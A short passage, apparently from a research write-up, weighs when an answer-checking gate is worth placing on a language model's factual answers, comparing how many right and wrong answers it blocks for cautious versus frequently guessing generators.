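The gate blocks about three wrong answers for every right one when the model guesses often. When the model is cautious, the gate blocks nearly five right answers for every wrong one, so it is worth using only if a wrong answer does about five times as much harm as a missing one. The real trade-off could be worse, because the mistakes a model still makes after good abstention training are the ones it was most confident about, and these may also be the hardest for a scorer to detect.

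For short factual questions, a general-purpose gate may not be worth using outside high-stakes settings when the generator is as cautious as Gemini 4 Argon. A gate that checks the answer against a source document or a test suite is easier to justify, because it can detect errors that the generator could not.
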